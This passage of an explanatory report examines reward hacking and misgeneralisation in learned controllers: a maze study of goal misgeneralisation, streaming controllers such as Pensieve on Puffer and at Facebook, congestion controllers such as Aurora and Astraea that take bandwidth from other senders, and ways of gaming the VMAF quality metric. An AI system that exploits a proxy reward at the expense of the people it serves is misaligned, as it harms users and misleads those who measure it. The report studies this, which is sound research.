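The second term penalises only the change in behaviour that the proxy gain doesn't account for. With r = 0.8, χ² = 24 and p = 2, the result is about −1.1, so a large gain in score is compatible with a substantial real loss. The geometry matches that of Karwowski and colleagues, with r in place of cos θ. Movement along the proxy raises the result, and sideways movement lowers it. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's second network had trained too little to estimate the visits well, and that some controllers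 still entered situations the reference had never reached. They did so less when that network was trained for longer.

### An adversary that changes only the conditions

All these remedies change what training maximises or how far it goes, whereas adversarial traces do neither. Let c be the conditions, such as a network trace, and J(π, R̃, c) the proxy return under them. Ordinary training maximises the average of this return over a collection of traces. An adversary changes which traces count, in the extreme case leaving only the worst one, but the objective still does not include the true reward R.

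Suppose policy A exploits the proxy, policy B serves users better, and A outscores B on every available trace. Then A also outscores B in the worst case and on every weighted average of the traces, and it has lower regret if regret is calculated from the proxy. Training will therefore favour A no matter which traces the adversary chooses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a stark example of this. One reward function rewards the controller whenever it takes action 1, and another whenever it takes action 2. They rank the policies "always 1" and "always 2" in opposite orders, and no change to how the environment responds can reverse either ranking. The paper treats errors in the simulated environment as a separate, severe problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and Pensieve's discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100. The paper's rule of thumb then excludes ranking errors larger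 than 1 only if the simulator's next-state probabilities are within about 1 in 10,000 of the real ones. Better conditions can reduce these simulator errors.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the boundary between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy, because the two define the task together. Harder conditions could therefore still discourage an exploit in some cases.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which nearly always lies in the top-left corner of a maze. A policy that just runs to the corner scores almost perfectly. An adversary that looks for mazes with high regret will pick those with the cheese elsewhere, because the corner-running policy earns little there. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum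 must also come close to the best true return on any mixture of the mazes. In experiments, training on randomly drawn mazes failed unless about 10 per cent had the cheese away from the corner, while the adversarial methods worked with 1 per cent. In a harder task with keys and chests, one adversary that had to estimate regret from past attempts did worse than random sampling.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour. The mouse's reward was correct, but the training data was too narrow to show the difference between the goals. This is a generalisation failure by the test used for the stopped car.

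Adversarial traces can reduce reward hacking proper only if the exploit lowers proxy reward on some trace the adversary can produce, and the adversary finds that trace. Suppose a streaming score penalises stalls too lightly, so a controller scores higher by keeping its buffer almost empty. Traces with frequent sudden drops in throughput can make the stalls so long that even the light penalty outweighs the gain from extra bitrate, and the controller learns to keep more video in reserve. If the score did not penalise stalls at all, the controller could not learn this from any trace. Even with the light penalty, the controller may not keep a larger reserve on other traces. If it can recognise a steady connection from its recent throughput, it can hold a reserve on the difficult traces and keep the buffer almost empty everywhere else.

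## Do streaming controllers with higher quality scores serve viewers better?

Streaming researchers can test a trained controller on real viewers in randomised trials, recording picture quality and stalls separately instead of combining them into one score. In two such tests published in 2019, the trained controller Pensieve failed to beat a much simpler rule at Stanford, while a similar controller at Facebook beat the company's hand-written one. The results differ partly because the teams used different scores and trained their controllers on different networks.

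### Pensieve and its score

The video in Pensieve's tests lasts 193 seconds and has 48 chunks. Mao and colleagues score each playback with the formula

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q(R) is the credit for that bitrate, Tₙ is the rebuffering time in seconds while the chunk downloads, and μ is the penalty per second. In the basic version, q(R) is the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps) and μ is 4.3, so one second of rebuffering cancels the credit for one chunk at the highest bitrate. If the player switches from 1.2 to 2.85 Mbps and rebuffers for half a second, the new chunk scores 2.85 − 2.15 − 1.65 = −0.95 points.

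In training, sixteen copies of the controller stream in parallel over different traces and send their experience to a central learner, which updates one shared neural network. A bonus for unpredictable choices keeps the controller trying alternatives, and it shrinks to a tenth of its starting size during training. The team trained on four-fifths of their traces and tested on the rest. Pensieve scored 12 to 25 per cent higher on average than the best existing algorithm.

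Because viewers differ in what they care about, Mao and colleagues also trained Pensieve on two other versions of the score. The logarithmic version gives equal credit for equal percentage increases in bitrate and sets μ to 2.66. The high-definition (HD) version gives 1 to 3 points for the three lowest bitrates and 12 to 20 for the three highest, with μ at 8. The table shows how many seconds of rebuffering would cancel the gain in score from playing all 48 chunks at a higher bitrate, calculated from these published weights.

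| Change in bitrate (Mbps) | Basic score | Logarithmic score | HD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.75 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| 1.20 to 1.85 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 54.0 |
| 2.85 to 4.30 | 16.2 | 7.4 | 30.0 |

Under the HD score, moving up to 1.85 Mbps could offset almost a minute of freezing in a three-minute video. The choice of score also changed what the controller did. In one test with the HD score, Pensieve downloaded chunks at the lowest bitrate until it had a large buffer, then jumped to 1.85 Mbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. The designers wanted this behaviour for viewers who strongly prefer HD, but a viewer who dislikes a blurry opening would consider it a fault.

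### Why one set of weights doesn't fit every network

Huang and colleagues, who designed the self-play method Zwei, argue that streaming services usually want to minimize rebuffering first and then maximize bitrate. A weighted sum of the two instead allows a higher bitrate to make up for more rebuffering.

This constructed example leaves out the penalty for changes in bitrate. Suppose one playback runs at 1.2 Mbps throughout and never stalls. Another runs at 1.8 Mbps, which adds 0.6 points for each of 48 chunks, or 28.8 points in total. Each second of stalling subtracts 4.3 points, so the higher bitrate offsets about 6.7 seconds of stalls. If the second playback stalls for 5 seconds, it still scores higher than the first, even though it does worse on the ranked goal.

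A controller that could foresee the network would rarely accept a stall in exchange for a higher bitrate, because it could mix bitrates instead. On a 2 Mbps connection, one second of stalling lets 2 more megabits arrive, enough to raise the bitrate of a single four-second chunk by 0.5 Mbps. That adds 0.5 points to the score, while the stall subtracts 4.3. Real controllers can't foresee the network, so when they make this trade, they are usually choosing a higher bitrate and risking a stall.

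Suppose the buffer is nearly empty and the connection has a 1 in 20 chance of dropping to 1.2 Mbps during the next download. Choosing 1.8 Mbps video instead of 1.2 Mbps adds 2.4 megabits to the chunk, which means 2 more seconds of stalling if the connection drops. The expected extra stalling is 0.1 seconds, which lowers the score by 0.43 points, while the higher bitrate adds 0.6, so the riskier choice has the higher expected score. Preventing this would take a penalty above 6 points per second of stalling, or above 30 if the drop came once in 100 downloads. For any penalty, some network has a risk small enough that the riskier choice still raises the expected score.

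A very large penalty on stalling would enforce the ranking in practice. Over 48 chunks, bitrate can add at most 192 points, so a penalty of more than 1,920 points a second would make even a tenth of a second of stalling outweigh any gain in quality. But nearly every higher bitrate carries some risk of a stall, so a controller trained with that penalty would stay at the lowest bitrate on all but the steadiest connections. Applying the ranked goal literally, without Huang and colleagues' allowance for near-ties in rebuffering, would cause the same problem.

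The conflict appears in both of the traces tested, a constant 0.5 Mbps link and a recorded mobile connection. In each, the choices that earn the highest weighted score differ from the choices that best meet the ranked goal. Two traces are enough to prove that a conflict can occur, but not to estimate how often it does.

They ran several algorithms over 142 recorded trips by bus, car, ferry, metro, train and tram, and Pensieve stalled on 17. On seven of those 17, a simple rule that matches bitrate to recent throughput did not stall. With the penalty of 4.3, the simple rule also scored higher on five of the seven, so Pensieve's stalls on those five were mistakes even by the standard it trained on.

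The score and the ranked goal disagree on the other two trips. On a bus trip, Pensieve averaged 1,586 kilobits per second with 4.6 seconds of stalls, while the simple rule averaged 933 with none. Pensieve scored about 56 points and the simple rule about 45. On a metro trip, Pensieve averaged 949 kilobits per second against the simple rule's 769, but stalled for 0.2 seconds. Many viewers would probably accept a stall that short, so the ranked goal, too, is only a proxy for what viewers want.

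Zwei never trained on the weighted score, but it scored higher on it than the existing algorithms, including Pensieve. Maximising the wrong score therefore can't be the only reason for Pensieve's poor results in these tests, because Pensieve did not maximise that score very well.

### Pensieve on Puffer

The Stanford test ran on Puffer, the television site operated by Yan and colleagues. Their main trial compared five algorithms over about eight months of 2019 and included 637,189 streams, 54,612 Internet addresses and 13.1 years of viewing. Viewers did not know which algorithm they had. Only 4 per cent of streams stalled.

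Pensieve's simplest rival was a buffer rule, which allows larger chunks when the player holds more seconds of video. Two others were planning algorithms that forecast throughput and choose the best sequence of upcoming chunks, one of them using deliberately cautious forecasts. The fifth controller was Fugu, the team's own combination of such a planner with a learned predictor of download times.

The team measured picture quality with SSIM, a formula that compares the compressed picture with the original.

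| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, decibels) | Variation in quality (decibels) | Average time on site (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
| Planner | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| Cautious planner | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

Pensieve's picture quality was 0.3 decibels lower than the buffer rule's, or about 7 per cent more distortion on this measure. Its stall rate looks slightly better, at 0.17 against 0.19, but the margin of error on each rate is between 13 and 21 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance. In Mao and colleagues' own tests, Pensieve had beaten both the buffer rule and the planners.

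The weight on rebuffering is an unlikely cause of Pensieve's poor results on Puffer. If a penalty of 4.3 were too small, Pensieve should have accepted more stalls in exchange for higher quality, but it did not. An earlier analysis by Yan and colleagues, which covered a smaller part of the trial, found that on slow connections Pensieve stalled less than the buffer rule and gave up considerable quality to do so.

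The cautious planner spent the least time stalled, so it would come first under a strict reading of the ranked goal. Its viewers stayed 31.0 minutes on average, while Fugu's stayed 33.6. Time on site is weak evidence of satisfaction, though. Fugu's advantage came entirely from sessions longer than three hours, and the researchers say they do not fully understand it.

### Reward or simulator?

The clearest evidence of a faulty reward on Puffer is that Pensieve delivered the second-highest average bitrate of the five algorithms but only the fourth-best picture. Pensieve's score uses bitrate to measure picture quality, but a still studio shot looks good at a bitrate too low for a football match. Fugu used less data than Pensieve and did better on picture quality, stalls and steadiness.

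Pensieve's score would probably rank those two the other way round, which is the pattern of reward hacking. A Puffer chunk lasts two seconds, so the difference between their stall rates is less than a thousandth of a second per chunk. At Pensieve's published weight, that difference changes the score by about 0.003 points, and almost any lead in bitrate outweighs it (again leaving out the penalty for changes).

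But the comparison is confounded because Pensieve received only average bitrates, while Fugu, both planners and even the buffer rule received the SSIM of every available version of the next chunk. The team could not adapt Pensieve's code to use SSIM. Some of its shortfall may therefore come from missing information, and Yan and colleagues accept that it might do better with SSIM. However, Pensieve was behind the buffer rule on bitrate as well as picture quality, which looks more like a failure to generalise.

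Fugu provided a much clearer test of the training environment. A second copy of its predictor was trained in an emulator that replayed American broadband measurements, with the same planner and score. On real connections, this copy performed far worse than every other algorithm in the trial. Only the training data had changed, so the reward can't explain the poor performance.

The results in emulation also didn't predict how the algorithms would rank on real connections. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least, and for most of the algorithms higher quality came with more stalls. The origin of the training data mattered much more than its age. Copies of Fugu trained on Puffer data up to 11 months earlier did as well as one retrained every day.

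Unfamiliar traces were probably not Pensieve's only problem. In January 2020, the team tested a version trained on throughput recorded from real Puffer sessions. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu in a comparison covering 244,028 streams. The remaining gap could come from the bitrate-based reward, the missing SSIM information or the simulator, whose replayed traces leave out effects such as other traffic and the controller's own influence on throughput. The trial could not separate these causes because it did not include a Pensieve with SSIM in both its inputs and its reward.

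### Tuning the weights at Facebook

Facebook's engineers wanted a controller that beat their existing one on bitrate, stall time and number of stalls all at once. That goal doesn't determine how a reward should weight the three measures, so Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, used a search procedure to choose the weights. Their reward had three adjustable weights, for bitrate, stall length and the occurrence of a stall, and two adjustable exponents that let the effect of bitrate or stall length grow faster or slower than proportionally.

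The engineers used constrained Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Each trial consisted of choosing the five numbers, training a controller on them until it stopped improving, and measuring its bitrate and stall rate on unseen traces in the simulator. A statistical model used the results so far to predict which settings were worth trying next. The aim was the highest video quality with a stall rate no more than 5 per cent worse than the existing controller's. The search began with 64 random settings and came close to the best available combinations of quality and stalling after only three more rounds. Far more settings improved quality than reduced stalls. For the live test, the engineers chose from the group with the largest reduction in stalls.

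The engineers judged each controller by its measured bitrate and stalls, so a high reward was no longer evidence of success. If some weights led a controller to gain reward by stalling more, the search would reject those weights because of the measured stalls. But it could not detect a fault in the measurements. Facebook counted bitrate as quality, as Pensieve does, so a controller that used more data without improving the picture would have passed. The search also chose one set of weights for all networks, so Huang and colleagues' objection still applies.

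Before the launch, the engineers replaced the neural network with a simple linear formula that imitated it, so that they could read and check the rule. In simulation this made stalls 0.8 per cent worse and quality 0.6 per cent worse. A linear rule trained directly had performed worse than the existing controller.

The live test lasted a week and covered more than 30 million sessions. The learned controller raised average bitrate by 1.6 per cent, cut stalls by 0.4 per cent and increased watch time by 0.2 per cent. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9 per cent and stalls fell by 2.4 per cent. The overall gain in bitrate was positive on every day of the week with 99 per cent confidence, but Yan and colleagues point out that the overall reduction in stalls is within the statistical noise.

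Facebook's live test can't show how much the tuned weights contributed to its controller's success, because no group of viewers had untuned weights. Several other things also differed from Puffer. The Facebook controller trained on more than 100,000 traces from the service where it would run. Its training method compared attempts over the same trace, which removed the luck of drawing a good connection and raised the final reward by about 12 per cent. It was tested against Facebook's own algorithm, and nobody has reported how that algorithm would have performed against Puffer's buffer rule.

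### Learning the score from viewers

Neither trial collected viewers' opinions of the video. One way to bring the score closer to those opinions is to replace bitrate with a measure of how the picture looks. *Comyco* (2019) does this with VMAF, a metric that compares a compressed video with the original. It combines VMAF with the other parts of the score in a weighted sum and checks the result against Waterloo Streaming SQoE-III, a public dataset for testing such scores.

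A more direct way is to fit the whole score to viewers' ratings, usually by training a model to predict each video's average rating. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, argue that relying on these averages can mislead a controller because people use rating scales differently.

In a hypothetical case, two viewers give video A a 3 and video B a 4, while a third gives A a 5 and B a 1. A has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.0, although two of the three viewers prefer B. The averages are the same whether the third viewer feels strongly or simply uses the whole scale while the others stay near the middle.

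Jade learns a quality score from the relative order of ratings rather than their values, then trains a controller on that score with reinforcement learning. Using only the order removes the differences between rating scales, but it also discards some information about how much a viewer minds a stall. Jade combines a weighted sum like Pensieve's with a neural network, which can represent preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as a dislike of stalls that depends on how good the picture was beforehand.

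Huang and colleagues report that Jade improved QoE by 8 to 38 per cent, depending on network conditions. It also did well on picture quality and time stalled, which is reassuring because those measures don't depend on the learned score. The QoE improvement calls for more caution, because training against a model of viewers' opinions can produce kinds of playback that nobody has rated. The direct check would be to show viewers the trained controller's streams, collect new ratings and retrain the score where it differs from them.

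A single score also applies one set of preferences to every viewer. Work on learning from viewers has since moved towards individual preferences, as in *Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Personal scores could settle the argument over how much stalling a sharper picture is worth by letting the answer differ between viewers.

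### The same controllers in other countries

Even with a better quality score, controllers could still perform poorly on unfamiliar networks. Puffer serves only viewers in the United States, from a single server at Stanford. By 2025 its best-performing controllers were Maguro and Unagi, both trained by reinforcement learning in simulators that replayed Puffer traces. Maguro's designers reported 78 per cent less stalling than with Fugu.

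Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, tested Maguro, Unagi, Fugu and the buffer rule elsewhere. They put servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch for an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds. Maguro's stall rate was 277 per cent higher than Fugu's, and Unagi's was 265 per cent higher. In São Paulo, both Maguro and Unagi spent more than 3 per cent of the time stalled. The buffer rule, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu, although its picture was worse.

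The controllers and their rewards had not changed between Puffer and the new test, so this looks like a failure to generalise. Fugu held up better, plausibly because only its predictions are learned, while Maguro and Unagi learned the decisions themselves. The test was small, with 510 hours of viewing, only 20 of them in Mumbai. Short sessions may also exaggerate stalling, because a player has buffered little video during the first minute.

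Hoffman and colleagues also found a reason to distrust long-running trials. Without retraining, the February 2019 version of Fugu spent about half as much time stalled in February 2025 as it had six years earlier. They suspect that viewers with poor connections gave up on Puffer while those with good ones kept coming back. If so, the controller's results improved because the people it served badly had left. Paying randomly recruited viewers avoids this problem, but researchers then can't learn whether those viewers would have stayed by choice.

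Controllers still get noticed for their scores in simulators. Yan and colleagues mention a contest, announced in early 2020 with a $5,000 prize, that graded streaming algorithms in a simulator replaying a throughput trace. Language models make it easy to write and grade thousands of candidate controllers in the same way. The simulator's errors can affect these programs as they can any others, and choosing the best of thousands favours candidates that happen to benefit from those errors. A field test of the finalists need not cost much. Hoffman and colleagues spent about $500 on theirs.

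## What does a congestion controller learn from a reward that leaves out other users?

A streaming score describes the playback of one viewer, who gets the benefit or the harm of each decision. A congestion controller's decisions also affect strangers on the same link, and Aurora's reward contains nothing about them. For each short interval, Jay and colleagues gave Aurora

reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

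Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of sent packets that the receiver did not acknowledge.

### What the formula pays for

Suppose a link carries 400 packets a second, its latency is 0.1 seconds when the queue is empty, and the queue holds 200 packets. If Aurora is the only sender and sends 300 packets a second, its reward is 3,000 − 100 = 2,900. At 400 packets a second, the reward is 3,900. At 440, the queue fills, which adds half a second of delay, and the link drops one packet in eleven, so the reward falls to about 3,220. The formula works well for a lone sender because the reward peaks when the sender exactly fills the link.

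When Aurora shares the link with an ordinary TCP sender and each sends 200 packets a second, Aurora's reward is 1,900. If Aurora jumps to 360 while the other sender stays at 200, the queue overflows, both lose 29 per cent of their packets, and Aurora's reward drops to 1,400. But TCP senders slow down when they lose packets. Once the other sender has slowed to 40 and the queue has drained, Aurora's reward rises to 3,500. Compared with staying at 200, Aurora would lose 5,000 points over ten intervals at 1,400, and four intervals at 3,500 would more than make up for that.

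So the formula rewards taking capacity from senders that back off. Jay and colleagues warned that a controller trained in competition with TCP might learn to cause occasional packet loss just to make TCP back off. Aurora can't have learned to do this, because it trained alone. Jay and colleagues left fairness as an open problem, as did Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023) in *MARLIN*, which describes a later learned controller.

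### Aurora beside other senders

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran several Aurora senders on an emulated 80 Mbps link, and one sender left the others with almost no bandwidth. When Aurora competed with Cubic, Linux's default version of TCP, it got 10 to 60 times Cubic's throughput.

Liao and colleagues blame the reward, and the relative sizes of its terms support their explanation. An 80 Mbps link carries about 6,700 packets of 1,500 bytes each second, so taking the other half of the link would add about 33,000 points. Filling the link's buffer would add 0.48 seconds of delay and subtract 480 points. Even the penalty for losing every packet would be only 2,000 points.

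That shows the behaviour would score well, but not that the score produced it. Aurora's training links ran at 1.2 to 6 Mbps, so the test link was 13 times as fast as the fastest of them. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project, retrained Aurora with the same reward and the same range of links, and their copies shared much better. They measured this with Jain's index,

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²)

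where xᵢ is the throughput of sender i and n is the number of senders. With two senders, equal shares give 1 and a complete monopoly gives 0.5. Two of their Auroras averaged 0.90, which is what a two-to-one split would give.

Those two senders together carried about 3.5 Mbps, well within the training range. Senders trained with the same formula therefore shared tolerably on links within that range but monopolised a much faster one, which suggests that the training conditions explain the difference. This isn't proof, because one test used a simplified simulator and the other used real packets. Mbrice and Liu suggest that their copy was gentler because it trained with random packet loss of up to 5 per cent, but the original Aurora trained with the same range of loss.

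The retrained Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as a simulated Cubic sender when the two shared a link, but Cubic's throughput was on average only 24 per cent lower than when it had the same link to itself. Most of the gap would have existed without any competition, probably because Cubic slows down after random losses that Aurora ignores. A high ratio can therefore come from a competitor that performs poorly even when alone, as well as from a controller that takes too much bandwidth.

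Mbrice and Liu also tried three repairs, changing one part of the training each time. The first added a penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share. The second gave the controller two extra inputs, including an estimate of how many senders were competing. The third quadrupled the loss penalty.

| Version of Aurora | Jain's index, beside an unmodified Aurora | Throughput as a multiple of Cubic's |
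|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.88 | 13.0 |
| Extra inputs | 0.86 | 11.4 |
| Larger loss penalty | 0.87 | 5.2 |

None of the repairs beat the unmodified pair in the first test, and only the larger loss penalty helped Cubic. The fair-share penalty contains almost no information about other users because it estimates the link's capacity from the sender's own rate and acknowledgements. When no packets are lost, the estimate equals the sender's own rate, no matter who else is on the link. Making this penalty two and a half times as strong lowered the index to 0.64. Each figure comes from a single trained copy, so the small differences may be due to chance.

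### The Sussex tests

The most thorough independent tests come from the University of Sussex. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) measured 6,270 data flows over 404 hours of emulation. They left out Aurora because an earlier Sussex study had found that its senders fill the link and crowd out all other senders, including those running Aurora. They tested learned controllers including Astraea, which Liao and colleagues designed to share bandwidth fairly, and Orca. They compared these with Cubic and BBRv3, a newer hand-designed protocol.

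In the basic fairness test, one flow starts on a 100 Mbps link, and a second flow using the same controller joins a quarter of the way through. The team compared the two flows' throughput over the last 500 round trips and ran each test five times. They varied the round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds and used small, medium and large buffers. The medium buffer holds as much data as the path has in transit at full speed, the small one holds a fifth of that, and the large one holds four times as much as the medium.

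Orca's reward has no fairness term either, but its designers expected it to share fairly, partly because it still runs Cubic underneath. With the medium buffer, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much as the other, a much worse split than Cubic's, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. But Orca shared better with the small and large buffers under the same reward, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. The Sussex tests can't separate the reward's effect from that of Orca's training or its mixed design.

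A missing reward term can't explain some of Orca's other faults. When four flows competed, Orca had the longest delays of the reinforcement-learning controllers, although its reward penalises delay. With the small buffer, it also sent so aggressively that it had to retransmit a lot of data. Either training did not optimise the reward well or the policy did not carry over to these links.

Every learned controller in the study responded poorly to changing network conditions. In each of 50 five-minute runs, the team sent a single flow and drew a new bandwidth and round-trip time every ten seconds. Astraea used less than half of the available capacity, and Cubic did best. The reward doesn't encourage this failure, since unused capacity lowers the score. Astraea's training never changed the bandwidth or delay within a run. Astraea also treats the shortest round trip it has seen as normal, so when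 the path gets longer, it reacts as if a queue had formed. When the team varied random loss instead of delay, Cubic's sending rate collapsed, but the learned controllers' rates did not.

### Putting the neighbours into training

The direct fix for a missing requirement is to add it to the reward. Liao and colleagues trained Astraea with two to five flows on the same emulated link, all sharing one policy and one reward. The reward rises with the flows' total throughput and falls with delay, loss, unsteady rates and unequal shares. The penalty for inequality is the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total.

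In the earlier example, taking 160 packets a second from a neighbour added 1,600 points to the sender's reward. Under Astraea's reward, the same move leaves total throughput unchanged, so it gains nothing and increases the inequality penalty. Liao and colleagues based that penalty on the standard deviation because Jain's index changes little when inequalities are small. A 60–40 split makes the penalty 0.1 before weighting, but would lower the index by only 0.04.

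Once deployed, each sender no longer receives the other flows' rates and has to rely on the habits it has learned.

Liao and colleagues report that Astraea scored an average of 0.991 on Jain's fairness index. After a flow joined or left, Astraea settled near the fair rate in 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.50 seconds for Orca. It also used 30 per cent less processor time than Orca, which they attribute to more efficient code. The main drawback is that Astraea can't easily continue learning after deployment, because its reward depends on other flows' rates.

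Mazilu and colleagues confirmed part of the gain. Astraea's flows shared capacity very evenly at round-trip times within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and less evenly from 160 to 200. With four flows at 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept far more than its share. This looks like a generalisation failure, because the reward includes fairness and sharing became less even outside the training range. Mazilu and colleagues also found that the published settings for the original tests turned on fair queueing, which makes the link itself divide capacity evenly and may therefore explain some of the original result.

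Astraea also failed to share bandwidth fairly with Cubic. With a large buffer, it gave up nearly all its bandwidth, because Cubic kept the queue full and Astraea's reward penalises delay. The reward does seem to encourage this failure, although training only with copies of itself may also have contributed. With the small buffer and several Cubic flows, Astraea instead took at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow.

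It is hard to say how much of Astraea's fairness comes from the new reward term, because Liao and colleagues also changed the training to run several flows together. They tried fairness weights from 0.05 to 0.35 and found that flows shared bandwidth evenly at all of them, but that range doesn't include zero. Training several flows together with each one rewarded only for its own throughput would separate the two effects.

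Another remedy is to change what the controller observes. Mazilu and colleagues describe Jury, a newer controller whose neural network receives only changes in delay and loss, with no information about bandwidth. The network outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a separate step picks one based on how much of the link the sender appears to occupy. In published tests, Jury still shared bandwidth fairly in conditions far outside its training range.

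*Canopy* (2024) adds requirements that software can check mathematically. Ordinary verification reports only whether a property holds for every input in some range. That gives training very little to work with, since a controller that nearly complies gets the same result as one that fails badly. Canopy uses an abstract interpreter, a program that passes a whole range of inputs through the neural network at once and calculates limits on the outputs.

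Suppose a property forbids speeding up while delay is high, and the calculated outputs range from −0.6 (slow down) to +0.2 (speed up). A yes-or-no check would only register a failure, but a graded check can measure how much of the output range complies, in this case three-quarters, and training can reward an increase in that fraction.

Controllers trained with Canopy remained adaptive and were more reliable on worst-case inputs than earlier learned controllers. The method requires extra computation during training, and someone has to write the properties. Canopy's properties cover performance and resistance to noisy measurements, not fairness, so they would not make up for the omission of other users from Aurora's reward. A fairness property would also be harder to check, because it depends on how several senders affect one another over time.

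### Unfairness without a reward

Protocols designed by hand can be unfair too. In tests by Liao and colleagues, an earlier version of BBR was about as unfair to Cubic as Aurora was. Mazilu and colleagues found that, with small and medium buffers, BBRv3 took two to three times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow. They also found that Cubic flows shared bandwidth unevenly with each other when their round-trip times differed.

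*Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) explains why sharing is hard for any sender that works alone. Suppose four senders share a full 4 Mbps link at 1 Mbps each. If a single sender at 3 Mbps replaced three of them and reproduced their combined traffic exactly, the remaining sender would observe no difference, yet its fair share would rise from 1 Mbps to 2 Mbps.

Fair protocols avoid this by following a common rule, which Agarwal and colleagues call a contract. The rule ties each sender's rate to a signal they can all measure. Under Reno, an older form of TCP, the rate is proportional to 1/√(loss rate). Senders that see the same loss aim for the same rate, and they keep adjusting until their rates match.

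Every such rule involves a trade-off. If the rate is proportional to 1/delay, a flow that crosses two equally congested links gets half the rate of flows that cross one. With 1/delay² it gets a quarter, but the steeper rule works over a wider range of link speeds and delay grows less as more flows join. Designers may also accept inequality to carry more data. If one flow crosses two 1 Mbps links and each link also has a local flow, equal shares deliver 1.5 Mbps in total, while shutting out the long flow delivers 2 Mbps.

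Agarwal and colleagues also tested three hand-designed protocols, Cubic, BBR and Copa, and found that small differences in timing could leave some flows with almost no bandwidth. With BBR, this happened when three flows had round-trip times of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds.

They then worked out the unwritten contract that Astraea had learned. On the links they examined, Astraea's rate is roughly proportional to 13.63 minus the queueing delay in milliseconds, so all the low rates correspond to delays just under 13.63 milliseconds. A timing error of 0.05 milliseconds changes the target rate by 1 per cent when the delay is 5 milliseconds below that limit, but by half when it is 0.1 milliseconds below.

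Agarwal and colleagues ran four Astraea flows over a shared 10 Mbps link, and ordinary timing noise was enough to starve some of them. The link was a quarter of the speed of the slowest one in Astraea's training, so unfamiliar conditions may have caused this. Agarwal and colleagues think the shape of the controller's rule matters more, and they suspect that rewards that favor low delay encourage such designs. If they are right, a controller can still be unfair with a fairness term in its reward, because the delay penalty helps determine how its senders coordinate.

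## Can a video quality score be gamed, and does adversarial training harden it?

Aurora's reward was faulty because it left out other users. A reward can also fail by measuring the right quantity badly. Bitrate, for example, was a poor guide to picture quality on Puffer, so many engineers use video quality metrics instead. Netflix's VMAF, one of the most widely used, is part of Comyco's reward. Ordinary photo-editing adjustments can raise a video's VMAF score without making the video look better. Researchers have tried patching VMAF, combining it with other measures, and retraining quality scores on the pictures that fool them.

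### How VMAF scores a video

VMAF, or Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion, compares each frame of a processed video with the same frame of the original. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues, 2019) describes its two stages. VMAF first calculates a few elementary features. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original frame's information survives, the detail loss metric measures how much fine detail is lost, and a motion feature measures the difference between neighbouring frames. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines these features into a single score, which is about 100 for an exact copy of the original.

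Netflix designed VMAF for professionally made films and television that compression or resizing has degraded. Its regression was therefore probably trained on few examples of how viewers react to a picture with more contrast than the original.

Developers of codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video, have good reason to optimise for VMAF. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Netflix uses the score to compare codecs and to choose the best resolution for a given bitrate. Netflix's *VMAF* documentation says the tool is also part of the standard test conditions of the Alliance for Open Media, the group behind the AV1 video format. A codec that reaches the same VMAF score with fewer bits appears to save bandwidth, whether or not viewers would find the quality equal.

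Learned codecs, which use neural networks to compress and decompress pictures, can also train directly on VMAF. They usually train to minimize the squared difference between pixels, which is a poor guide to what people notice. VMAF-torch, a version of VMAF, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, which is the information a neural network needs to raise the score.

### Raising the score with ordinary adjustments

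Zvezdakova and colleagues tried two common photo-editing adjustments. Unsharp masking exaggerates edges, and histogram equalisation raises contrast by spreading brightness values over a wider range. They applied these to four high-definition videos and compressed the results at 3 megabits per second. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best settings found so far, to search for settings that raised VMAF without lowering SSIM, the older picture-quality formula that Puffer used.

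On a time-lapse of a bay, some equalisation settings raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening raised VMAF on two of the other videos but not on a crowd scene. The team did not ask viewers to rate the results, so the experiment did not establish which metric was right.

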